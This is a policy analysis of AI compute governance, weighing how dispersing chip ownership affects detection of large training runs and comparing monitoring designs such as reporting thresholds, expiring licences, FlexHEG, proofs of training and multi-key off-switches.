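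Dispersing ownership of compute would reduce today's oversight less than opponents tend to suggest. Officials still depend mostly on developers to declare their own training runs, so they have little ability to detect runs that they could lose. They also benefit from informal scrutiny by journalists, evaluators and rival companies, who all watch the same few developers closely. Most of that scrutiny would continue if the number of developers stayed small.

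The loss of visibility from dispersal can look much larger when measured against the oversight governments could build than against the oversight they have now. Central reporting by cloud companies and regular inspections would both be much easier with few owners than with many. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials now detect 20 of every 100 secret runs and dispersal would reduce that to 10. They would miss 90 runs instead of 80. If a better system could detect 90 and dispersal would reduce that to 50, they would miss 50 instead of 10. People who agree on all these figures can still disagree about how much visibility dispersal would lose, because they measure the loss against different systems.

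Barnett thinks governments should plan for the better system now, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and they would be hard to gather up again. He would therefore limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and offer them cloud access instead. The argument has some force even for people who doubt that governments will act soon, because governments could still change their minds later if chips stayed concentrated.

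But that option loses value each year it goes unused. A system that could reliably find any group of 2,900 H100s would detect a run that produces today's 10^26-FLOP abilities for only about 2.1 years, assuming threefold gains in efficiency. After that, it would be useful mainly for detecting newer and more demanding abilities. If governments rely on voluntary accords during those years, keeping compute concentrated will have protected much less than it could have.

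## Which ways of spreading ownership keep large runs visible?

How well officials can see large training runs depends partly on how many owners the chips are divided among and where the chips are kept. Having about a hundred owners looks worse for oversight than having five or tens of thousands, because officials would have to watch a hundred owners who could each train a large model alone. Keeping the chips in a few inspected buildings would solve much of this problem, but whoever ran the buildings would have a lot of power over the owners.

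### A million chips, divided three ways

Suppose a million H100s, about a sixteenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025, are split equally among 5, 100 or 62,500 owners, and each owner keeps its chips at one site. As before, each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations per second and sustains 40% of it.

| | 5 owners | 100 owners | 62,500 owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s per owner | 200,000 | 10,000 | 16 |
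| Power per owner | 255 megawatts | 13 megawatts | 20 kilowatts |
| Top speed per owner (operations per second) | 2 × 10^20 | 10^19 | 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Time for one owner to reach 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 days | 29 days | 50 years |
| Time for one owner to reach 10^26 FLOP | 14 days | 290 days | 500 years |
| Owners who could reach 10^25 FLOP alone in 100 days | 5 | 100 | 0 |

The largest sites in the table are realistic in size, since Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's New Carlisle data centre had about 300,000 H100-equivalents. No other sites in the table exceed the 2023 executive order's reporting limit, which was 10^20 operations per second. Each of the hundred medium-sized owners could pass the European Union's training threshold within a month while running at a tenth of that limit.

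The number of owners who can do a large run alone therefore rises as the chips go to more people, and then drops to zero. With equal shares, it peaks at:

**total chips ÷ chips needed for the run**

A run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days takes about 2,900 H100s, so a million H100s could equip at most 345 owners to each do such a run alone. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the maximum is 34 owners. If the chips were split evenly among more owners than the maximum for a given run, no owner could finish it in 100 days without help.

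This is awkward for supporters of dispersal, because the ability to train alone would also make an owner independent. An owner with 10,000 chips could build its own model if the big developers treated it badly. An owner with 16 could rent them out for about $280,000 a year at $2 per chip-hour, a good income but very little bargaining power. So people who want owners to be truly independent probably want something like the middle case, where the formula also gives the highest chance of at least one catastrophe.

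But shares don't have to be equal. If five companies had 100,000 chips each and 31,250 small owners had 16 each, the small owners would hold half the compute, but only the five companies could train a large model alone. That seems safer than a hundred equal owners. But it would leave the five companies very powerful, and the small owners would have to organise before their half gave them much power.

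The middle case, with a hundred owners, would be hardest to oversee under a reporting rule written for five. Officials could make it easier by lowering the 2023 limit to 2.9 × 10^18 operations per second, which would cover every owner able to complete a 10^25-operation run in 100 days. A site drawing 13 megawatts is also fairly conspicuous, and one team of inspectors could visit all hundred owners in a year, whereas the 62,500 small owners would need 625 teams.

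### What pooling and cheaper chips change

As Kryś and colleagues point out, low-communication training changes how people can use compute but doesn't reduce how much they need. In the worked example, this kind of training helps medium-sized owners most. Three of them together would have 30,000 chips, enough for 10^26 FLOP in 97 days. Tests by Charles and colleagues suggest that splitting a run among so few sites loses very little efficiency.

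Small owners would need far more partners. If spreading a run across sites lost no efficiency, 181 of them would have enough chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. But if each eightfold increase in the number of sites multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, as Epoch AI's rough estimate implies, the run would take about 640 owners. Matching a 10^26 run at a single site would take about 11,000, or 18% of all small owners. The last two figures extrapolate the estimate far beyond anything tested.

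An organiser could quietly approach two other owners, but if it had to approach 640, some would probably reveal the plan. It might instead rent the owners' chips without telling them the purpose, but customer checks could then apply. So low-communication training makes secret runs much more plausible when compute is spread among a hundred owners than among 62,500.

Cheaper hardware has a slower effect. If chip performance per dollar keeps doubling every two to two and a half years, a medium-sized owner that replaced its chips for the same money would have the equivalent of 29,000 H100s in three to four years, enough to do a run of 10^26 FLOP alone in 100 days. An owner with 16 H100s would need 15 to 19 years to reach the equivalent of 2,900.

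Better algorithms would get the small owner there much sooner. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, then after 4.7 years 16 H100s would be enough to reproduce abilities that take 10^25 FLOP today. If chips also got cheaper, this would take a little under four years. Each of the 62,500 owners could then reproduce those abilities without the others' cooperation. Very wide dispersal therefore protects against secret training for only a few years, unless the owners' chips are somewhere officials can inspect.

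### Many owners in one building

The table compares giving each owner its own building with three arrangements that divide control of compute but keep the chips together.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse a run? | Who can see it? | Can owners continue if the operator or government objects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each owner has its own site | Nobody, unless the law requires permission | The owner and any inspectors | Yes, until someone cuts the power |
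| Many owners share an inspected site | The site operator, and the government through it | The operator and inspectors | Only if they can move their chips |
| Owners hold tradable shares of capacity | The operator and whoever runs the market | Both of them | No, but they might sell their shares |
| Public compute | Reviewers and the computing centres | Reviewers, centres and partly the public | No, because users own nothing |

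Suppose the hundred owners put their chips in five shared sites, with 20 owners and 200,000 chips at each. Officials would have five sites to visit instead of a hundred, and each would draw 255 megawatts, far too much to hide. Reporting rules would have to count all the chips at a site together. The 2023 order counted chips connected by fast links, so 20 owners with separate networks might have claimed 20 separate clusters, each below the limit.

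When different owners keep their chips in the same building, the operator may still not know who uses them, as in Malaysia. To make a large run visible, the operator would have to record who owns each rack and measure each rack's power use and network traffic, and inspectors would need to see those records.

Universities go further on a small scale. UC Davis's Hive cluster had only 44 GPUs in June 2026. The *Hive Grant Language*, a standard description for use in grant applications, calls it a "condo" cluster. In that model, research groups usually pay for part of a machine and get priority on their part, while one team runs all of it. A single program schedules Hive's jobs, so the operators can see whose job is running, on how many machines and for how long. UC Davis's *Acceptable Use Policy* sets the same rules for all users of Hive and ten other named systems, which are associated with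 different parts of the university, including the medical school and the college of engineering.

Hive shows that divided ownership can work with central visibility, but university departments have much less reason to distrust one another than rival companies or countries do. Rivals would want protection from the operator, who controls the power, the network and physical access. A contract could let the operator cut off an owner only for listed reasons, and let the owner remove its chips. To do that, an owner with 10,000 H100s would have to move 1,250 servers to another site with 13 megawatts to spare, which might take months and which officials would notice.

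An operator that also trained models, or had a stake in a company that did, would have a reason to obstruct the owners who competed with it. An operator that only ran buildings would be safer, and so would a site that the owners ran jointly. But 20 owners who all wanted to train without being questioned might choose a lax manager, so outside inspectors would still be necessary.

No contract protects an owner from the government of the country where the site is. A government could order an operator to switch off one owner's racks or everyone's, and this would be easier with five shared sites than with a hundred private ones. Putting the five sites in different countries would help, because an owner with 2,000 chips at each would still have 8,000 if one government shut it out. The owner could then reach 10^25 FLOP in 36 days instead of 29.

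The same arrangement would make it harder to stop a dangerous run. No single government could switch off more than a fifth of the owner's chips, and officials in one country would see only a fifth of the owner's activity unless the other countries shared their records. Sites in several countries therefore suit people who mainly fear an abusive government, as long as those countries have agreed in advance to exchange records and act together in an emergency.

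### Shares that owners can trade

Owners could instead hold shares in a site's capacity, without owning particular chips. A million H100s provide 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, so each of a hundred equal owners would get 87.6 million. Owners could sell time they didn't need, and they wouldn't have to run hardware themselves.

Shares of this kind make medium-sized owners more capable. An owner with 10,000 chips needs 290 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 70 million chip-hours. If the owner could concentrate its year's entitlement into a shorter period, it could finish the run in 100 days on 29,000 chips.

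Trading would also undo dispersal among small owners. Each of the 62,500 owners would have about 140,000 chip-hours a year, so a developer could buy 70 million chip-hours from 500 of them for about $140 million. Because the chips are housed together, the developer would avoid the losses of scattered training and therefore need only 500 sellers, rather than the 11,000 partners in the earlier example.

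If shares change hands through one official market, nobody could gather enough of them for a large run unseen. The market's records would show who was accumulating capacity, and the operator would see the job when it started. The market could limit how much any one buyer holds, or require larger buyers to explain how they plan to use the computing time. It would still need to find out who was behind each buyer, but a single office could do that.

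A share is a weak form of ownership, however, because an owner who falls out with the operator or the government has no chips to take elsewhere. The owner may be able to sell the share or sue for its value, which would protect the owner's money but not its ability to train a model. Tradable shares would therefore suit people who want to spread the income from AI, but they offer much less to people who want owners to be able to refuse a government or a large company.

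### Public compute and its conditions

Governments can also own chips and let people apply to use them. In the United States, the main national programme is the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers free use of computers, data and software. Applicants must describe a large run before they can start it. According to slides from the NAIRR Pilot, they submit a proposal of under three pages, which is read by two or more reviewers, depending on the size and complexity of the request. A committee with members from every organisation that provides resources then matches the chosen projects to computers.

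Under the *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* as they stood in 2024, the NAIRR Pilot posts each project's title, summary, and leader's name and institution on its website. Project leaders send short updates after one month and three months, and write a final report. Projects should normally finish within six months.

Unlike commercial cloud companies, NAIRR starts by establishing the purpose of the work and who is responsible for it. This helps oversight, although a summary doesn't prove what somebody later runs on the machine. The reviewers' criteria include whether the team needs advanced computing and has the experience to use it. A reviewer could also object that a project looked dangerous, but would need to know enough to recognise the danger from three pages.

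The programme is also too small to provide much evidence about frontier training. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), a guide for researchers at the University of California, Riverside, recommends it for training jobs that need hundreds of H100s or older A100s. Running 300 H100s continuously for six months would provide about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the European threshold. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to let a stranger use public compute for a run fifty times that size.

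Other research programmes show how little protection users have. ACCESS, an American programme that connects researchers with computing centres, requires users to keep their details current and verifiable under its *Acceptable Use Policy*. Users who break the rules can lose access, and ACCESS reports illegal activity to the authorities. Empire AI, New York's public computing project, can change its terms, and suspend or remove users who break them, without notice. These rules are sensible for shared university equipment, but under them a group that relied on public compute because it distrusted powerful institutions would depend entirely on the operator's goodwill.

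California is considering a more ambitious option, a public computing cluster named CalCompute. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which also contains the state's 10^26 threshold, calls for a plan for the cluster. The state would have to fully own and host it, preferably within the University of California. The law sets no conditions for users, but a consortium is to recommend them by 1 January 2027, including a way of deciding which people and projects to support.

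Even that request takes effect only if the state funds it, and in May the state left CalCompute out of its budget. An independent group then formed a consortium itself with the responsible agency's approval, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). The group includes researchers from seven Californian universities and is due to report by 1 January. The University of California Academic Senate's *UCACC minutes* (2026) record that the university's technology chiefs were also considering a regional consortium with federal funding.

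The consortium's director, Daniel Romo, makes much the same political case as other supporters of dispersal. He told StateScoop that people feel helpless about AI and that "we need to reintroduce some democracy into this technology." Safety testing is only a small part of his plans for CalCompute. A state report in November gave it more weight, recommending that independent researchers use the cluster to test advanced AI systems. Public compute could then improve oversight of private developers, as well as being easy to oversee itself.

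The same report proposes that the state fund CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay their auditors. The surcharge probably wouldn't pay for a large cluster. Renting 10,000 H100s for a year costs about $175 million at $2 per chip-hour. An illustrative 10% surcharge would raise that much only if developers spent $1.75 billion a year on audits. But the money could come from elsewhere, and during his campaign, California's next governor, Xavier Becerra, supported funding CalCompute.

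The report also recommends letting state officials order an emergency shutdown of dangerous AI systems when companies refuse to contain them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If the state adopted both ideas, it would decide who could use the public chips and could also stop some work on private ones. Public compute makes people less dependent on large companies but can make them more dependent on the government. Independent reviewers and published reasons for refusing a project would help, and the consortium could recommend both.

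### Sparing small owners without missing large pools

Governments that can't choose where chips are located have to rely more on reporting. A low limit on each owner's holdings makes secret runs harder to organise but also produces many more reports from honest owners. The table shows this tradeoff for a million H100s and a run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, ignoring the efficiency lost when training is spread across scattered chips.

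| Owners report if they have more than | Most owners who would report | Fewest unreported owners who could do the run |
|---|---|---|
| 2,900 H100s | 345 | 1 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1,000 | 3 |
| 290 H100s | 3,450 | 10 |
| 16 H100s | 62,500 | 181 |

Lowering the limit enough that a secret run needs one more accomplice can require reports from up to 345 more owners, or up to about 5,500 more for the world's stock of 16 million chips. That is a lot of extra reporting for how much harder it makes secrecy, especially if owners have to report monthly, as the November 2026 export rule requires for some chips. A hundred owners reporting monthly would file 1,200 reports a year, which a small office could read, but 62,500 owners would file 750,000, nearly all of them about harmless work.

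A tiered rule could do better. Owners with at least 2,900 H100s would report individually, because they could do a large run alone. Smaller owners would report nothing unless they linked their chips to other people's, in which case the group would count as one holding. If 640 small owners formed a pool, its organiser would send in one report with the total and a list of members, and the other 61,860 small owners would not have to report.

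Officials could add together the chips held under common control, as California's law does with revenue. This would catch a developer that split its chips among 50 subsidiaries, but not a pool of independent owners. To catch the pool, the rule would also have to add together all chips used in the same training run.

The November rule's test for linked data centres is close to what officials would need, but it may be too broad for small owners. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the test covers sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data "as a unified whole". A company that kept a backup copy of its files at a second firm's data centre might be unsure whether it had to report. A rule about training could avoid this by counting only chips that exchange updates to the same model.

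Small owners also need to know in advance whether a rule applies to them. When California reviews its definitions, it has to consider whether developers can work this out before they begin training, and how hard it is. Someone who contributes 16 chips to a pool can't know how many the other members have. The organiser should therefore have to report the total, and each member should only have to check that the pool is registered. If a pool had no organiser, the members' software could block connections beyond a set number of chips until the pool was registered, though members could alter the software.

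A rule that applies only above a set amount of computing power leaves small buyers alone, whereas an exception to a broader rule still requires them to show that they qualify. The first approach seems much fairer when nearly all small buyers are harmless. Holland & Knight report that the November rule scrapped an earlier plan to require export licences worldwide, along with an exception for small amounts of computing power.

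People running a secret pool wouldn't register it. Kryś and colleagues think officials might detect one from how much data groups of chips exchange and which internet addresses they contact, but only if cloud companies share this information. Where owners keep chips in their own offices, officials would have to rely more on the pool's members. If joining an unregistered pool were an offence, each member would have a good reason to ask what the pool was for, and some might report it.

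## Can monitoring be built so that it does not itself concentrate power?

A government that knew where every AI chip was could find the hundred owners behind a secret training run, but it could also find owners it disliked for other reasons. If it could also switch chips off remotely, it would have great power over the world's compute without owning any, and dispersing ownership would have achieved little. Several designs try to avoid this by giving the overseer less information or by dividing the power to act among several parties. The most promising designs let owners prove what their chips did, but they aren't ready for large runs and may come too late for the AI abilities that worry people today.

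### Seeing, verifying and stopping

Registries, location checks and electricity records let officials see where chips are and roughly how people use them. Verification lets officials confirm a particular claim, such as that a training run used less than 10^25 FLOP, ideally without learning anything else. A power to stop lets somebody disable the chips.

Detecting dangerous training requires the power to see as well as the power to verify, because a developer who never declares a run makes no claim to check. It doesn't require the power to stop a run, although a government that finds a dangerous one will want to end it. A court order and the electricity company can shut down chips in one building, but a remote off-switch would be much faster if the chips were at a hundred sites in twenty countries. Off-switches are therefore most useful to officials when chips are widely dispersed, which is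 also when owners have most reason to fear them.

Sastry and colleagues warn that corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse a chip registry. But even with a registry, a government that wants to seize chips from a hundred owners has to send people to a hundred places, and somebody may object or go to court. With a remote switch, it could cut the owners off in a few keystrokes. It therefore seems reasonable to demand much stronger safeguards for remote switches than for registries.

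### Licences that run out

The simplest off-switch is a licence that expires. CNAS (2024) proposed adding a security module to data-centre chips that would need a new key from time to time, from either the manufacturer or a regulator. Some software already works this way. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a minimal version that a firmware update could deliver. The details vary, but the process is roughly as follows:

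1. The chip produces a random number, and its owner sends this to the regulator with a request for a licence.
2. The regulator signs a licence for that number with a secret key, so nobody can forge the licence or use an old one again.
3. The chip checks the signature and adds an allowance, such as a set number of operations.
4. Each computation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the chip stops or slows down until it gets a new licence.

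*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version by Kulp and colleagues at the think tank RAND (2024) in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. A training run that normally takes 100 days would then take about 27 years. Intel already uses a similar idea, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

Suppose each licence allows 10^21 operations, which would last an H100 about 29 days at 40% utilisation. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use 100,000 licences, and a regulator would notice one developer asking for that many. But if a hundred owners shared the run, each would ask for only 1,000, which is normal for anyone keeping 290 chips busy for about 100 days. The regulator would still have to find out what the chips were doing. Licences therefore help less with detection than one might expect, yet they let the regulator punish any single owner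 by refusing to renew.

Kulp and colleagues also describe a "Fixed Set", in which a chip can communicate at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. If the manufacturer set the group permanently, nobody would control the restriction afterwards, which would appeal to chip owners. But training methods that need little communication between chips make slow links much less of an obstacle, so the restriction is likely to become less useful each year.

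### Chips that vouch for their own work

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple propose FlexHEG, a hardware design meant to support many different rules, including ones nobody has thought of yet. One or more AI chips sit in a sealed enclosure with another chip, called a guarantee processor, which monitors the data going in and out and signs statements about it with a private key. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the processor erases the key, so it can no longer produce credible statements. It could also destroy the AI chips by blowing microscopic fuses.

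The statements could cover how much compute a run used, what data went into it, or what the chip did not do. FlexHEG could therefore help officials add up the parts of one run, which is the problem they find hardest when ownership is dispersed. If all 29,000 chips in a hundred-owner pool had guarantee processors, the pool could in principle produce one signed total with no double counting. Officials wouldn't need each owner's records or the model itself.

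Whether FlexHEG concentrates power depends on the rules loaded into it. In its mildest form, it lets owners prove what they choose or what the authorities ask about. But the same processor could also block anything its rules forbid. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Petrie and colleagues themselves doubt that fully automatic enforcement is feasible, partly because countries would see it as violating their sovereignty. They suggest that operating licences could require approval from all or a majority of an agreed set of governments.

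An owner could reasonably worry that a government would demand the mild form first and add enforcement later, since both use the same hardware. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for the processor, which would help by letting outsiders check what it can do. The owner would also need to know who can change the rules. Requiring many parties to approve the original firmware gives little protection if one company or government can replace it without anyone else's consent.

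### Proving what a run did without showing it

A developer could also prove what happened in a training run by letting somebody repeat small pieces of it. Jia and colleagues introduced this idea as "proof of learning". Yonadav Shavit, who worked on related methods with Dami Choi and David Duvenaud in 2023, adapted it for regulators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how his scheme would work:

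1. During training, the chip's firmware regularly saves a snapshot of the model's parameters.
2. It computes a hash of each snapshot, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the parameters, and stores it or sends it to a server the inspectors trust.
3. Inspectors later choose a sample of chips and collect their logs.
4. The developer supplies a record of the training that is supposed to explain the fingerprints. Both sides check it on a neutral group of computers that they have agreed to trust.

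One way to check a training record is to start from one snapshot of the model, repeat the training that followed, and see whether it produces the next snapshot. If neutral computers do this and report only whether the record passed, the inspectors don't have to see the model or its data.

Inspectors can repeat a random sample of the run instead of all of it. Suppose a record has 10,000 segments and the developer has faked 1% of them. If inspectors repeat 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance of choosing at least one fake (1 − 0.99^300). That takes 3% of the original compute, though for a run of 10^26 FLOP the neutral site would still need 870 H100s for 100 days.

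Sampling chips also works well when ownership is dispersed. A run on 29,000 H100s uses about 0.18% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If inspectors checked 1,000 chips at random, they would have an 84% chance of finding at least one from the run, whether it had one owner or a hundred. The logs would still exist after the run ended, so the inspectors wouldn't have to catch it in progress. A run of 10^25 FLOP uses a tenth as many chips, so inspectors would have to check 10,000 to have the same chance.

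This requires a list of chips to sample from and firmware that owners can't turn off. It also requires being able to tell when a chip's fingerprints don't match its owner's explanation, which current methods can't guarantee. Shavit leaves secure and efficient versions of the protocols to future work. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why, would remove the need for a neutral site, but he considers them too slow for training on this scale. South and colleagues have since used them to verify tests of finished models, which is a much smaller job.

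Still, this approach seems to offer the best balance between oversight and independence. Inspectors learn whether a run obeyed a rule but gain no way to stop the next one. An owner who refuses to cooperate might face a fine or a visit, but the owner's chips keep working.

### Weekly signatures from international bodies

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants technology that helps people defend themselves without handing power to a central authority. In *d/acc* (2025), he says he would start by making people legally liable for harm. But if he became convinced that something stronger was necessary, even he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two, to give people time to prepare for dangerous AI.

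Under his proposal, industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets the hardware run only if it receives three signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of those bodies would have no military ties. If any of them refused to sign, the hardware would stop.

The same signatures would work for every device, so Buterin's three bodies couldn't stop one device without stopping them all, including those in their own countries. A regulator that issues separate licences, by contrast, can cut off a political opponent and spare its friends. Buterin particularly wants to prevent exemptions for armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI. A country that makes its own chips could presumably leave out the trusted part, and he relies on random inspections to deal with that.

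The scheme can't detect a dangerous run, because a weekly signature doesn't show what any chip is doing. It also can't stop one run without stopping all the others. Somebody else would have to notice the danger and persuade at least one body that it justified stopping nearly all AI work. At $2 per chip-hour, a week without 16 million H100-equivalents would cost about $5.4 billion in lost computing alone.

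Even a 99% cut would leave 160,000 H100-equivalents, enough for five simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP if one group could gather them. Buterin wants to slow down the most advanced AI, and a cut that size would probably do that. It would be much less effective against a group that only wanted to reproduce an existing ability.

### Who should hold the keys?

Splitting a switch among several parties can prevent any one of them from abusing it, but the voting rule matters a lot. Suppose three bodies hold keys and decide independently. When there is no good reason to stop, each has a 5% chance of refusing to sign because of a mistake, a hack or a political motive. In a real emergency, each has a 20% chance of signing when it should refuse.

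| Rule for keeping chips running | Refusals needed to stop them | Chance of wrongful shutdown | Chance of failing to act in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body, which must sign | 1 | 5% | 20% |
| All three must sign | 1 | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Any two must sign | 2 | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| Any one must sign | 3 | 0.01% | 48.8% |

Suppose three bodies decide independently, each with a 5% chance of wrongly refusing to sign and a 20% chance of missing an emergency. If all three must sign to prevent a shutdown, one wrong refusal is enough to cause a wrongful shutdown, so the chance is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. The system fails to act in an emergency only if all three bodies miss it, which has a chance of 0.2^3, or 0.8%. If any two signatures are enough, a wrongful shutdown requires two wrong refusals, and a failure to act requires two bodies to miss the same emergency. The chances are then about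 0.7% and 10%, both lower than for a single body.

"All three must agree" can therefore describe opposite systems. Buterin requires all three to agree that the chips may keep running, so any one of them can stop the chips. If all three instead had to agree on a shutdown, as in the last row of the table, the chips would keep running in nearly half of all emergencies.

On these figures, Buterin's rule looks reckless unless a missed emergency is far worse than a wrongful shutdown. If only one decision in a hundred involves a real emergency, requiring two signatures instead of three prevents about 140 wrongful shutdowns for each extra failure to act. Someone who thinks one such failure could kill most of humanity would gladly accept 140 expensive shutdowns to avoid it, while someone who expects AI accidents to be bad but limited would prefer the two-signature rule.

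Weekly signing can also cause accidental shutdowns. If each body has a one-in-a-thousand chance of accidentally missing any given week, Buterin's rule gives a 14% chance of an accidental shutdown each year. With the two-signature rule, two bodies would have to miss the same week, and the yearly chance falls to about one in 6,000. A grace period of a few weeks would make accidents much rarer under either rule, but it would also delay a deliberate shutdown.

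The calculation also assumes that the bodies are independent. If one government controls two of the three, it can provide both required signatures itself, and so can shut everyone down or keep the chips running over the third body's objection. Choosing bodies that don't answer to the same people probably matters more than choosing the number of signatures.

Plan A, a recent proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, would eventually let either of these rivals halt the chips in data centres at any time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Each would therefore have a way to respond if the other broke the deal. Other countries would get a share of the compute, but either government could switch it off. That might be acceptable to countries that mainly fear an AI catastrophe, but it falls well short of the independence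 that supporters of dispersal want.

### How close are these designs to working?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how ready they are. The table shows the ratings most relevant here.

| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspections in person | Deployable now |
| Remote checks that use existing chip security | Near-term |
| The same checks, secure against hostile governments | Needs research and development |
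| Licences that the chip itself enforces | Needs research and development |
| Built-in off-switches | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG statements | Needs research and development |
| Proofs of training | Needs research and development |
| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Speculative |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and companies or governments may have made more progress in private. But the ratings fit what the designers say. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG can work, but say that strong physical security could take several years and that early versions may have to compromise on it. The H100 already has security features that can confirm which software a chip is running, but these currently don't support work spread over many chips, which any large training run requires.

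Joint approval of training runs by several key-holders is the most useful safeguard against abuse, but also the least developed. No one has built a prototype, and its designers haven't settled who would choose the key-holders or what would happen if one stopped responding. A government in a hurry could therefore get a system controlled by one key-holder long before it could get one controlled by three, which is a good reason not to accept the single-key version as a temporary measure.

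*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* is more optimistic about licences, suggesting that existing chips with certain common security features could support them within a year. The two judgements are compatible, because a firmware licence might be good enough for companies that mostly obey the law. It would be much weaker against a government or a determined criminal group, since the H100's protections don't cover physical attacks on the chip.

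For stronger designs, the taxonomy cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years before the new chips are common enough. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability will fall at least 420-fold in that time. Training that now takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days would take about 69 H100s for the same 100 days after five and a half years, and four or five after eight years. These designs might help control the frontier models of the 2030s, but they will probably arrive too late to contain today's abilities.

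### Nvidia's case against switches

Nvidia argues that any remote switch would make its chips less secure. Its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such switches a gift to hackers, because anyone who found a way to use one could disable hospital scanners, air-traffic systems and much else. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* identifies the writer as the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., and dates the post to August 2025. Nvidia was then under pressure from some American lawmakers, who wanted access to its chips, and from Chinese officials, who claimed that secret access already existed.

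Reber's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted people's communications but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and it reduced people's trust in the technology. Reber also rejects comparisons with features that let people disable a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use those.

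Nvidia's argument is strong against a switch that one party controls, especially a secret one, though Nvidia also has a commercial interest in making it, because customers in other countries may not buy a chip that the US government can turn off. An open design with several key-holders addresses part of this concern, because a hacker who stole one key couldn't forge approval with that key alone. Under Buterin's rule, though, a hacker could still stop all the chips by preventing one body from signing.

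Splitting the keys also doesn't protect against a flaw in the switch itself, which every chip would share. One of Petrie's designs scatters 10,000 small security blocks across each chip, so disabling one achieves little. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* questions whether blocks so small leave room for proper protection. FlexHEG's single enclosure is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure, which Reber objects to.

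His criticism mostly does not apply to proofs of training. If someone broke such a system, inspectors might believe a false record or a developer's secrets might leak, but hospital scanners would keep working. The objection therefore supports verification without an off switch more than it supports having no oversight hardware at all. Limiting controls to industrial equipment, as Buterin proposes, would also protect most of the devices on Reber's list, provided they don't rely on chips in a data centre.

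### Would it take control of all computing?

If critics such as Mueller are right that governing AI compute means controlling all distributed computing, every design above either fails or becomes a system for supervising everyone's computers.

At present, AI chips differ enough from ordinary ones that officials can leave personal devices alone and still cover nearly all the hardware that could carry out a frontier run. Astral Codex Ten points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so almost nobody owns one by accident. The post also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Nobody could organise that many devices secretly.

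Mueller's argument gets stronger over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that first takes 5–10% of the world's devices would take roughly 0.06–0.12% four years later. Buterin similarly expects whatever takes a supercomputer now to be possible on a laptop about five years later, and for that reason he calls both liability and the pause button temporary stopgaps. Plan A would consider taxing or redesigning consumer chips if production was on course to double. A government that tried to contain the same abilities forever would therefore end up where Mueller predicts, but it would not have to if it only wanted a few years to build defences.

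### Who would control the controllers?

Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's rules with US regulation of addictive medicines. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, which is a nuisance but hasn't produced a surveillance state. Plan A would treat chip factories, large buyers and data centres similarly. There are also fewer AI chip factories than drug factories, so there would be fewer sites to inspect.

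The comparison with drug regulation is a good reply to people who say that any registration is tyranny. But it supports monitoring much better than it supports off-switches, because a drug inspector can't make every pill in the country stop working. In an economy that depends on AI, losing access to compute could also do far more damage to a company or a country than losing one medicine would.

Plan A would ban new open models while making companies publish their research so that others could catch up. The post itself raises what may be the plan's hardest problem, which is that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban and leave out the publishing requirement. Any package that balances new controls with protections for small owners has this weakness. Writing both into one law helps a little, but it would be safer to make the controls stop working if the protections lapse, for example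 by requiring a signature from a body that represents the owners.

Large AI companies can also capture a licensing office slowly. They have more money and staff to influence it than small owners do, and might persuade it to set conditions that only large companies can meet. Verification makes this harder, because the office checks a fixed claim, such as a compute total, and doesn't decide who deserves to train a model. Plan A's public database of training runs would also let owners and journalists check whether officials treat everyone alike.

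### Chips that people already own

New hardware does not cover the 16 million H100-equivalents that were already operating at the end of 2025. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists retrofitted parts, firmware changes and software changes as alternatives to redesigning the chip. A firmware update would be the quickest, but an owner has little reason to install one that lets someone else switch off the chip. Governments could make updates a condition of repairs or cloud contracts, though that would mostly reach owners who were already cooperating.

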